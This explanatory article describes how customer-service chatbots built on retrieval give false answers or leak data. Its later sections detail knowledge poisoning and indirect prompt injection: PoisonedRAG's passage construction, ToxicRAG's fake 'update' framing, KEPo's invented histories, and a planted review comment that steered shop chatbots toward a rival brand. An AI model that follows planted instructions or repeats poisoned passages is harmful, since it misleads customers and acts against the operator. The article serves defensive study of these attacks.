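# False information and data leaks in customer-service chatbots

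## How a customer-service chatbot gets its answers

A customer-service chatbot is a program on a company's website or app that answers customers' questions in ordinary conversation. Older chatbots follow rules. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes decision trees and keyword lists that trigger replies written in advance. Newer chatbots pass the question to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the model writes a new reply each time. This lets the chatbot handle questions nobody foresaw, but nobody checks the reply before the customer reads it.

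The operator is the company that puts the chatbot on its site and in whose name the chatbot answers. A reply can harm the operator by being false or by revealing information about another customer or company. The place to look for the cause of either problem is the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes an answer. Much of that text comes from people other than the customer who asked, and some may come from people the operator has never dealt with.

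### How common these chatbots are

The CFPB, a US regulator, estimated that over 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, but much of the industry then still relied on simple rule-based systems. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), covers language-model chatbots on ordinary websites and examines 17 chatbot plugins. These plugins are ready-made software that site owners with no programming skill can add to a website to connect it to a commercial model from a company such as OpenAI.

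Seven of the 17 plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and the other ten work on any site. The team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces each plugin leaves in a page's code. It found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. Two of the plugins, which together accounted for 1,182 sites in April, have no figure for August, so part of the increase may come from counting more plugins rather than from wider use.

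Some sites with traces of a chatbot in their code do not have a working one. When the researchers visited 200 of these sites in September 2024, 162 displayed a chatbot, and 125 of those chatbots answered. Thirteen of the chatbots that did not answer had run out of their OpenAI quota.

The count also excludes large platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, which Kaya and colleagues considered more expensive, more complex and generally less prone to the weaknesses they were looking for. Their sample is mostly small businesses and organisations, though it also includes local governments, universities and international airports. Their findings about plugins may not apply to a bank or an airline that runs its chatbot on one of the large platforms.

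### From the chat box to the reply

When a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can return a water bottle she has already used, her question is a small part of what the model receives.

The context opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. These typically set the chatbot's role (such as sales agent for a shop), its tone and some limits. Kaya and colleagues recovered the system prompts of 219 live chatbots that ran on the most popular plugin, and found that 76% were minor variations on templates from the plugin's supplier or elsewhere. Of the prompts, 97% included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's scope.

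The conversation so far comes next in the context. The model retains nothing between replies, so the context has to include it with every new question. Some plugins store this record on a server. Eight of the 17 left it in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back, so a visitor could forge it.

The software then searches the knowledge base, the stored documents from which the chatbot draws facts about the company, and puts the passages that best match the question into the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

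Some questions need information that isn't in any document, such as where a customer's parcel is now. For these the model can call a tool, which is a program that the operator has connected to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, describes the process. Instructions in the context list the available tools and explain how to send a message to each one. The model writes a message to a tool instead of to the customer. The software runs the tool and adds its output to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer context. This repeats until the model ends its turn with an answer to the customer.

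Tools are fairly new in this part of the market. The most popular plugin in the UCSB sample added them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. The most common tools were web search, appointment booking, and functions that operators had built themselves, such as order tracking.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

The model receives text from the operator, the customer, a few web pages and perhaps an order database as one long sequence. Each message has a message role (system, user, assistant or tool) that identifies who supplied the text, with "assistant" used for the model's own earlier replies. The software attaches these labels, and the model cannot check them. OpenAI notes that developers can even send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. OpenAI reserves the system role for itself and provides a separate developer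 role for companies that build on its models, so an operator's developer message serves as the system prompt.

Companies that make models train them to rank the roles. Wallace and colleagues introduced this ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order that OpenAI now uses: system, then developer, then user, then tool. They also define it exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies. Go down the roles from the highest, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

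Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless doing so would break a higher-ranking one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop forbids its chatbot to give free shipping. The shop also gives the chatbot a customer's saved preferences, which it may use only for style. These preferences include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. The correct response is to include the thank-you line and refuse free shipping.

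Text from tools ranks lowest. By OpenAI's default, instructions inside tool output or quoted text have no authority, and the model should treat them as information. But instructions and information can be hard to tell apart. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data, since the same e-mail can be content in one conversation and a directive to share confidential project details in another.

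When instructions conflict, training makes a model likely to follow the higher-ranking one but cannot guarantee it. Guo and colleagues further trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on deliberately conflicting instructions. Its average score for following the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the improved model still failed about one time in eight.

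The ranking that models learn also has fewer than five levels, because developers fix the role labels during training, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. An operator has no standard label that ranks the shop's own returns policy above a stranger's product review when both arrive as retrieved text.

A more basic limit is that the hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions. A retrieved sentence that gives the wrong returns period is not an instruction, so a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly can still repeat the error. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that training the model can reduce the harm from bad text that reaches it, but does not by itself keep that text out of the knowledge base.

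### Retrieval, step by step

What the customer learns about the shop therefore depends heavily on which passages the software picks. Long before she asks her question, the software collects the documents and splits them into passages, or chunks. Search generally matches short, coherent passages more reliably than whole articles, according to *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), an account of an industrial system. *Before the Ticket* (2026) describes how a help desk for users of high-performance computers split 849 web pages into 5,388 chunks of up to 900 characters, each with its section heading in front.

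An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (384 of them at this help desk), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the vectors in an index. When a question comes in, the same embedding model converts it too, and the software compares it with the stored chunks. One common measure of similarity is the inner product. For a question q and a passage p with n numbers each, it is

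s(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

and a higher score means a closer match. The software ranks the chunks by score and passes the top k to the model. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses k = 5 in its main experiments.

Working systems add more steps. Vector search can miss an exact term, such as the name of a command, so the help desk also runs a keyword search. It takes the 40 best chunks from each search, and another model rescores them all. The best six go to the language model with instructions to answer only from those chunks, cite the pages, and refer the user to a person if the chunks are not enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an earlier step in which the software rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a customer-support design, the model itself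 runs three to five queries, fetches whole articles and copies out its evidence word for word. A program rejects the output if the copied text does not match the articles.

Splitting documents into chunks can separate information that belongs together. *RAGAL* (2026), about a technical-support assistant at a government agency, examined 1,362 old support tickets that contained database scripts. With chunks of 1,024 characters, 73% of the tickets had the script entirely cut off from the description of the problem, so a search could find the problem without the solution. The developers then made the software return the whole ticket. On 27 test tickets, the assistant's answers went from including 46% of the key identifiers in the real solution to 83%. A shop's returns policy can be split in the same way, with a 30-day rule in one chunk and the exception for used goods in the next.

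The similarity score doesn't measure whether a text is true. Last year's returns policy will get nearly the same score as this year's because they use nearly the same words, and an angry review about returns may score almost as high.

### Who can write to the context

Four parties can add text to the model's input: the operator, the supplier of the chatbot software, the customer, and outside authors whose writing the software collects.

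| Part of the context | Who can write to it | Role it should carry |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator; supplier, through templates and tool descriptions | System or developer |
| Current question | Customer | User |
| Conversation history | Customer and model; the customer alone, if the software accepts a forged history | User and assistant |
| Retrieved passages | Operator; outside authors; past customers, through old support tickets | Tool |
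| Tool results | Operator's databases; outside authors, through web search | Tool |

Text from outsiders mostly reaches the chatbot through the reviews, comments and forum posts that visitors write on the operator's own site. The supplier also has a less obvious influence, since its software determines which role the retrieved text carries. Among the 15 plugins in the UCSB study that collected such text from websites and inserted it into the context, only one used the tool role. Three used the user role, four the assistant role and seven the system role. In those seven, a visitor's review could carry the same authority as the operator's instructions.

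### False answers and disclosures

Xu and colleagues classify attacks on retrieval systems by the property they break. An attack on integrity makes the system produce content the attacker chose, while an attack on confidentiality extracts knowledge that a policy protects. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's failures when nobody is attacking. It may give a customer false information, or it may disclose information to the wrong person, even if that information is accurate.

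A model can disclose only text that it memorised in training or that has reached its context. The risk of a leak therefore depends largely on whose records the software can fetch, and for whom. The supplier of the most popular plugin in the UCSB sample served about 7,600 sites in April 2025. Each company on such a shared platform is called a tenant, and the platform has to prevent one tenant's searches from returning another tenant's documents.

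A false answer has four possible causes, and the reply can read the same in every case. Someone has to inspect the context to tell the causes apart, but only two of the 15 plugins that collected website text showed operators which passages the model had received.

Outdated company documents can cause a chatbot to give false answers. For example, it may accurately repeat a returns policy that has since changed. Many chatbot plugins re-collect the website's text on a schedule, but this helps only if someone has corrected the old page.

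A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces without anyone having planted it. According to the CFPB, this happens because the underlying statistical methods are poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect data. Retrieval gives the model better material, but the model may still fill gaps in the retrieved passages with something plausible.

In a misleading conversation, the customer supplies the falsehood, for example by insisting on a discount that does not exist or by typing instructions meant to override the operator's. Text that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is direct when the outsider types it into the chat. The person who sees the result is normally the person who caused it, so someone who shares a screenshot of an absurd reply may have provoked that reply.

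An outsider can plant text where the chatbot will retrieve it, so that a customer who asks an innocent question gets the result. Planting false passages in this way is called knowledge poisoning. If the retrieved text contains instructions that the model follows, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the customer's chat. Researchers measure these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of trials in which the chatbot gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 attack papers, 42 of which were about poisoning before retrieval. Some chatbots on live sites also use text that outsiders can write. Kaya and colleagues checked 100 online shops and found that the chatbots at 13 of them repeated details from customer reviews. The team planted nothing, so they did not test whether an attack on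 those shops would have worked.

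## Planting false passages that the chatbot will retrieve

A false passage in a knowledge base must meet two conditions to affect the answer a customer gets. The software must rank it among the top k passages for the customer's question, and the model must give the false answer even if it also receives true passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Its attack, first described in a 2024 preprint, uses a separate piece of text to meet each condition. Later researchers commonly use this attack as the baseline for their own.

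### An example with a returns policy

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days and states this rule on one page of its knowledge base. An outsider has added a passage that promises 90 days. A customer asks how long she has to return an item, and the software gives the model the three best-matching passages (k = 3). The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank with nothing planted | Rank with one planted passage | Rank with three planted passages |
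|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: 90 days | 0.88 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Planted: 90 days, reworded | 0.86 | – | – | 2 |
| Planted: 90 days, reworded again | 0.84 | – | – | 3 |
| Returns policy: 30 days | 0.82 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Exception for used goods | 0.74 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| How the shop pays refunds | 0.66 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The planted passage only has to beat the third-best genuine passage, so any score above 0.66 would be enough. At 0.88, it pushes the refunds page out of the context, and the model receives the 90-day passage together with the real policy. The model might then give either figure or mention both, depending on how it handles the contradiction.

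Three planted passages fill all three places, so the real policy drops to fourth and the model never receives it. Nothing in the context then contradicts the 90 days. If the software retrieves k passages, an attacker who wants to hide a true passage needs k planted passages that all score higher than it does. A published success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many passages the attacker planted for each question and how many the software retrieved.

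### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

The attacker chooses M target questions Q₁ … Q_M and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then adds N passages per question. If D is the genuine knowledge base and G is the set of planted passages, the attacker wants the G that maximises

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ ; E(Qᵢ ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

Here E(Qᵢ ; D ∪ G) is the set of k passages that the software retrieves from the combined collection, and LLM(…) is the model's answer based on them. The bracket equals 1 if that answer matches the attacker's chosen answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate over the target questions.

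The attacker cannot solve this directly without access to the model, so Zou and colleagues treat each passage separately and look for one that meets both conditions. The conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question matches it extremely well but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text, P = S + I, where S gets the passage retrieved and I carries the false answer.

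A language model writes I, a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives I to a model as its only context and asks the target question. If the model does not give the false answer, the language model writes another version of I. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

The choice of S depends on what the attacker knows about the embedding model. In the black-box version the attacker can neither inspect nor query it, and uses the target question itself as S, because nothing resembles a question more closely than the question. In the white-box version the attacker has the embedding model's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available one. The attacker can then adjust the words of S to raise the similarity score:

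S = argmax over S′ of Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ + I) )

where f_Q and f_T convert the question and the passage into vectors. In both versions the attacker cannot read the knowledge base or query the chatbot's model.

Testing each piece alone shows how much it contributes. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the software always retrieved a passage that only repeated the question, but just 3% of answers were false. The false text without the question in front succeeded 69% of the time, since only about half of those passages reached the top five. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts from different articles, the false text alone succeeded every time. For some questions, therefore, an attacker can succeed with a clear false statement on the right subject, without adding text to help the software retrieve it.

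### What the PoisonedRAG tests found

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three sets, with five planted passages per question and k = 5. The third set, MS-MARCO, draws on web pages. They used eight answering models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and several open models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the eight models.

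| Question set | Genuine passages | Correct answers before the attack (PaLM 2) | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The researchers also checked the replies by hand for five of the models on Natural Questions, which lowered the measured success rate for GPT-4 in the black-box version from 97% to 92%.

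These rates come from the most favourable case for the attacker, which corresponds to the last column of the returns example. When the researchers planted five passages and retrieved five, planted text made up 96% of what the software retrieved on Natural Questions and all of it on HotpotQA, so the model seldom received a true passage. When they retrieved 50 passages instead, genuine text outnumbered planted text by about nine to one, and black-box success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high for five planted passages in a collection of five million.

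The size of the collection made little difference. The team built a chatbot on a copy of English Wikipedia with about 21 million passages, and the black-box attack still succeeded on 94–100% of questions. A planted passage competes only with the few genuine passages that closely match the same question. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search repeatedly before it answered, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets.

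The planted passages also had almost no effect on questions that the attacker had not targeted. The black-box version of the attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 such questions. An operator who tested the chatbot on ordinary questions could easily miss the problem.

### Attacks with a single passage

An outsider may get only one chance to add text. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG passages against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with k = 5. On HotpotQA questions, one planted passage put the false answer into 60% of replies, and five put it into 96%.

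Even 60% is too high, because the test counts any reply containing the false answer as a success. If the shop's chatbot replied that one passage mentions 90 days but the policy is 30, a search for "90 days" would record a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong therefore used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to check whether each reply endorsed the false answer. The success rate with one passage fell from 60% to 35% on HotpotQA, with another 9% uncertain, and from 64% to 42% on Natural Questions. They also read 20 replies that the text search had counted as successes only after they switched on a defence. In 14 of these, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

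The wording of a single passage can recover much of the lost effectiveness. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as an update. Its planted passage acknowledges the previously correct answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and attributes the new answer to a list of supposed authorities. If the model also receives the genuine passage, the two no longer plainly contradict each other, because the planted one gives a reason why the genuine one is out of date. In the returns example, the 30-day page would look like the old policy.

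With one such passage planted per question and five passages retrieved (k = 5), the attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO, across four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 22–46% when it was also limited to one passage. Two earlier single-passage attacks came closer. CorruptRAG, which labels the true answer outdated, reached 55–77% in its better version, and AuthChain, which adds a chain of evidence and an authority, reached 53–83%.

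Once a planted passage is among the top k results, its content can matter more than its exact rank. On Natural Questions, a PoisonedRAG passage ranked first in 90% of searches and a ToxicRAG passage in only 47%, but ToxicRAG produced more than twice as many false answers with most of the models.

The ToxicRAG figures are rough for several reasons. From each collection, the researchers kept only the genuine passages linked to their target questions, which left 115–127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. Each figure comes from one run, and the attacks may have faced different questions. DeepSeek's chat model both wrote the planted passages and judged whether they had worked. Under nominally the same settings, the same attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B in the main table but 71% in a separate comparison of embedding models. Differences of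 a few points between attacks therefore mean little, though the large gap between ToxicRAG and single-passage PoisonedRAG probably holds.

### Attacks on graph-based retrieval

Some systems build a knowledge graph from their documents instead of giving stored passages directly to the model. A language model extracts the people, things and relations in the documents and connects them in the graph. The software then groups related items into communities, summarises them, and answers from the parts of the graph that fit the question. This process breaks up a planted passage before anyone asks a question, and what remains of it may have few connections to the rest of the graph.

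Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *KEPo* that PoisonedRAG is much less effective against GraphRAG, Microsoft's graph-based system, than against ordinary retrieval. Its average success rate was 79.8% with ordinary retrieval. With GraphRAG, it was 40.1% in local search, which looks for individual items close to the question, and 10.7% in global search, which ranks whole communities of related items by their summaries. A few planted sentences can hardly dominate the summary of a large community. The researchers tested questions about stories, medical questions, and general questions that require several steps of reasoning, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer supported the attacker's claim.

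The KEPo attack connects the false claim to facts already in the knowledge graph. The attacker starts from the answer the system currently gives and invents a dated sequence of events leading to the false one. The false claim comes last, so it looks up to date. KEPo raised the success rate against GraphRAG to 72.2% in local search and 31.7% in global search. With ordinary retrieval, it did no better than PoisonedRAG, at 79.8%.

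Chen and colleagues explain the effect through conditional perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text Y is after a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For example, a false claim of 10 tokens that contradicts the known facts and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has a perplexity of 10. An attacker could put 10 tokens of invented history in front of it. If the history has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and makes the claim almost certain to follow, the whole text has a perplexity of 10^(8/20), or about 2.5.

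Most of this drop in perplexity comes from the extra length, so the argument is weaker than it seems. If the longer text were just as improbable as the bare claim, its perplexity would still fall to about 3.2. The experiments give better evidence. In LightRAG, a simpler graph system, removing the invented history lowered success on the story questions from 63% to 37% in local search and from 51% to 29% in global search.

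### Targeted and generic false documents

PoisonedRAG, ToxicRAG and KEPo all require the attacker to know the question. *Poisoning the Well*, an undated report from Salesforce, which sells AI agents, tests what happens when the false documents fit the question less exactly. The researchers used gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from OpenAI, as agents that search several times before they answer. The questions came from BrowseComp, a set of difficult research puzzles. The team took the false answers from mistakes other models had made on the same puzzles, which left 641 usable questions.

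A targeted document met every requirement in a question and named the false answer. For the generic documents, the researchers split each question into three facts and wrote a false document about each. They added the documents to a collection of more than 100,000 genuine ones and used a keyword search. With the larger model, the targeted documents succeeded on 22.9% of questions and the generic ones on 18.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer matched the false answer exactly, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

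The small difference suggests that an attacker doesn't need the exact question, but the comparison was not quite even. The generic attack used three documents per question, and the targeted attack used one. The facts for the generic documents also came from the questions themselves, so the attacker knew more than the general topic.

In another test, the researchers placed a targeted document directly into the search results. About 80% of answers were false, and it hardly mattered whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. If the two tests are comparable, the agent found the planted document in fewer than three in ten cases when the researchers didn't place it in the results. The attacker's main obstacle was getting the document retrieved. Once the agent had the document, it searched less and reported more confidence in its answer, even when it found nothing to support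 the claim.

### How far the results carry over to customer service

Most of these experiments use questions about encyclopedic facts, such as who played a role in a film. The model may have learned the answer in training, and Chen and colleagues observe that models can correct a planted claim that clearly conflicts with what they learned. A model won't have learned a small shop's returns policy in training, so it has to rely on the passages it receives, which should make a planted passage more effective. None of the experiments isolates this effect. In the closest result, KEPo succeeded less often in GraphRAG's local search on questions the system had answered correctly before the attack (63% against 72% overall), but those correct answers could have come from retrieval as easily as from training.

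Companies also often state a policy in only one document, so a single planted passage competes with a single true one. The smallest ToxicRAG collection happened to be similar, with little more than one genuine passage for each of its Natural Questions, and the attack succeeded most often there. It succeeded less often on HotpotQA, which had two genuine passages per question, and least often on MS-MARCO, which had about 90. This pattern fits the idea that more genuine passages weaken the attack, but doesn't confirm it, because the question sets differ in other ways too. A shop that repeats its 30-day rule on its returns page, in its terms and in its list of common questions would give the model more true text to weigh against a false passage. For a discount that doesn't exist, there may be no genuine passage to contradict the planted one.

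The attacker must know the target question and be able to add text to the knowledge base. Knowing the question is easy in customer service, where thousands of people ask about returns and delivery. Differences in how customers word their questions give little protection. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after planting their passages, the success rate of their black-box attack on PaLM 2 fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. There is less evidence about attackers who know only the subject that customers will ask about. Of the 15 evaluation studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 14 mainly used fixed questions.

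Write access is a much bigger assumption. The experiments add the passages directly to the collection, but a company writes most of its knowledge base itself, and an outsider can only get text in through the reviews, posts or web pages that the chatbot software collects. A 90% success rate measures how often the attack works once the text is in the collection. The chance that a particular shop's chatbot will repeat a planted falsehood also depends on how likely an attacker is to get the text in.

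Real retrieval software can also weaken a passage that worked in a simple test. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, examined what happens when the software splits a planted document into chunks and has a second model rescore them. They compared the best chunk with the whole document:

retention = (highest score of any chunk) / (score of the whole document)

In their tests, chunks reliably survived the rescoring when this ratio was at least 0.70. With chunks of size 128, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, and every document fell below 0.70. An attack that the team designed to survive splitting kept a median of 0.81. But the loss depends on the length of the planted text. PoisonedRAG's false statement is only about 30 words long, so the 900-character chunks of the help desk described earlier could hold both the whole statement and the question.

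Adding keyword search to vector search can also stop some attacks. Thornton (2026, *Semantic Chameleon*) tested 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 documents from a security forum. Each attack relied on two planted documents, with wording optimised for vector search. Vector search alone retrieved both documents in 38% of the attacks, while the combined search retrieved both in none. When the attacker optimised for both kinds of search, the combined search retrieved both in 20–44% of the attacks. These figures measure only retrieval, not false answers. Keyword search is probably less of an obstacle for black-box PoisonedRAG, which repeats the words of the question. Salesforce's false documents succeeded in a system that used only keyword search.

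The answering models tested are mostly old or small. PoisonedRAG's main results come from models that were current in 2023 and 2024, and ToxicRAG's from models small enough to run on a single computer. The newest commercial models in these tests are Claude 4 and a version of Gemini, which Chen and colleagues used in LightRAG. KEPo's success rate in local search was 58–76% with Claude 4, 60–72% with Gemini, and 59–75% with the older Llama 3.1. Using a newer model did not by itself make the chatbot much harder to mislead, at least when the false passage looked like a plausible update.

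## How outsiders' text enters a company's knowledge base

To mislead a live chatbot, a false passage must first get into the text the software collects. It often enters through a feature the operator set up for ordinary reasons, such as a review form or a web search. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI assistants, describes the underlying problem as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page has the right to decide its content, but not to direct someone else's assistant.

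### Routes into the context

| Route | Who can write | How long the text lasts | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping of the company's own pages | Any visitor who may post a review or comment | Until someone deletes the post and the software collects the page again | The post itself, but often not which answers drew on it |
| Live web search | Anyone with a web page, including intruders on other people's sites | As long as the search service returns the page or a copy of it | Often only the chatbot's reply |
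| Support threads and tickets | Customers and support staff | As long as the ticket stays in the searchable archive | The ticket, which staff probably read when it came in |
| Shared documents | Everyone who can edit the file | Until someone corrects the file and the software reads it again | The file, and past versions if the system keeps them |
| An insider's edit | Employees, contractors, anyone with a stolen login | Until someone notices | The changed page, which looks like any other company page |

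Kaya and colleagues examined the first route in detail. The entries for the other routes mostly follow from how the software works.

On the researchers' test pages, 15 of the 17 plugins scraped third-party text along with the company's own. The scrapers mostly discard a page's structure and keep all its visible text. A visitor can tell a review from a product description by its position on the page, but in the knowledge base both are plain text and can end up in the same chunk. Many plugins scrape the site again on a schedule, so a new review can get in without any action by the company. The same applies to guest blog posts, community wiki pages and social media feeds that the site displays.

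The second most popular plugin, which about 3,400 sites used in April 2025, can also copy the page a visitor is viewing straight into the chatbot's context. Because the software includes the whole page, a planted review on it would reach the chatbot without having to outrank other text.

When a chatbot searches the web, the results bypass the knowledge base and go directly into the context for that one conversation. A planted page therefore has to keep appearing in search results to affect the next customer. The operator does not control who writes these pages.

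An attacker can submit a support ticket simply by posing as a customer. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists tickets and product reviews as legitimate channels that can carry planted text into a knowledge base. The government support assistant described earlier drew its answers from old tickets, so text from one person's ticket could reappear in an answer to someone else. An employee who reads the ticket might notice something odd, but the attacker described in the framework writes instructions that human reviewers can't see. Hidden instructions may not get through the plugins' web scrapers, which mainly keep visible text.

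Many plugins also accept uploaded documents, such as a list of common questions. Anyone who can edit the original can change what the chatbot tells customers. An insider who changes the returns policy replaces the true passage instead of adding a false one beside it. An employee can do the same by mistake. Kaya and colleagues did not study this route or attacks in which someone breaks into the website.

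An operator can read a planted review on the site, but it is much harder to discover that the review caused a wrong answer. Two of the 15 plugins show the retrieved text in their own logs, and with five more the operator can find it in OpenAI's logs. The other eight, including the most popular plugin, show operators only the customer's question and the chatbot's reply. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* points out that a filter that checks only customers' messages doesn't help, because the customer's question is innocent. A single planted document can affect every customer whose question retrieves it.

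### Reviews in the chatbots of live shops

To find out whether reviews reach chatbots in practice, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots gave specific details from the reviews.

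The researchers posted nothing on the shops' sites, so this result measures exposure to attack, not successful attacks. Their questions also named a customer and a product, which made the right review easy to find. A chatbot might not have retrieved that review for an ordinary question about returns.

The 13% figure probably underestimates exposure, though. The team asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several chatbots refused to talk about specific customers, so the team couldn't tell what was in their knowledge bases. The check also covered only reviews and comments, not the other places where outsiders can write. With a sample of 100, the true share among shops that use this plugin could be from about 7% to 21%. For a shop that displays reviews, the more relevant figure is 13 out of 36, or more than one in three.

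Kaya and colleagues reported the risk to the suppliers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had acted on it by the time the study ended.

### A planted comment in a simulated shop

The team built a simulated shop so they could test an attack without tampering with a real site. They took 35 product pages from the website of Nalgene, which sells reusable water bottles, and split them into 600-token chunks, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 300 tokens.

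In the simulation, an attacker posts a comment on the page of one bottle. The comment begins with the product's name, so that the software will retrieve it, followed by an instruction for the chatbot to search the web for Hydro Flask, a rival brand, and present the results. The structure is the same as in PoisonedRAG, except that an instruction replaces the false answer. A customer who knows nothing about the comment then asks about the bottle. The researchers counted the attack as a success only if the chatbot searched for Hydro Flask and included links from the results in its reply.

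They tested 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. For each model they varied three things:

- The system prompt. The unhardened version made the chatbot a friendly sales agent. The hardened version also told it to refuse tasks outside its role. Both followed prompts that the team had found on live sites.
- Tags around the retrieved text. Some software encloses retrieved text in tags that mark it as data, and some does not.
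- The place of the retrieved text in the context. The software could append it to the system prompt, or insert it as a separate message under the system, assistant, user or tool role.

The team ran each combination ten times. The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs. The row for a separate system message covers only OpenAI's models, because the others accept just one system message.

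| Where the software put the retrieved text | Unhardened, no tags | Unhardened, tags | Hardened, no tags | Hardened, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate system message | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With an unhardened prompt and no tags, the attack worked in 4.1 of 10 runs when the software appended the text to the system prompt, and in 1.3 of 10 when it used the tool role. Appending to the system prompt is also more common. Three plugins do it, and the most popular plugin probably does too, although the researchers inferred this from the chatbot's answers. Together these four plugins served about 11,700 of the 17,474 sites in April 2025. The only plugin that used the tool role served 557 sites.

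The averages combine very different results from individual models. When the software appended the text to an unhardened system prompt without tags, six of the 11 models never followed the comment. GPT-4.1 followed it in five runs out of ten, Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all ten. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the more advanced models are better at following instructions in the system prompt, including those added by a stranger. Under the tool role, the count fell from ten runs to none for o4-mini and from nine to one for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from ten to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

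Ten runs are too few to call a model safe. An attack that works with probability p has a (1 − p)¹⁰ chance of failing ten times in a row. For p = 0.26, that is about 5%, so a model that never followed the comment in ten runs could still follow it about a quarter of the time.

The other two precautions gave mixed results. Without tags, hardening the prompt lowered most of the averages but raised the one for user messages from 3.1 to 3.8. Much of that increase came from GPT-4o, which went from no successes to nine. Tags greatly reduced the success rate when OpenAI's models received the text as a separate system message. But when Google's models received the text in the assistant role, tags raised the average from 3.0 to 6.0 under the unhardened prompt.

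A determined attacker might do better than these figures. The team wrote five versions of each planted text, tested them on some of the models and picked the most effective one, but did not adapt it to each chatbot. In a smaller follow-up, blunt commands were sometimes about four times as effective as prompts that claimed to update the chatbot's role.

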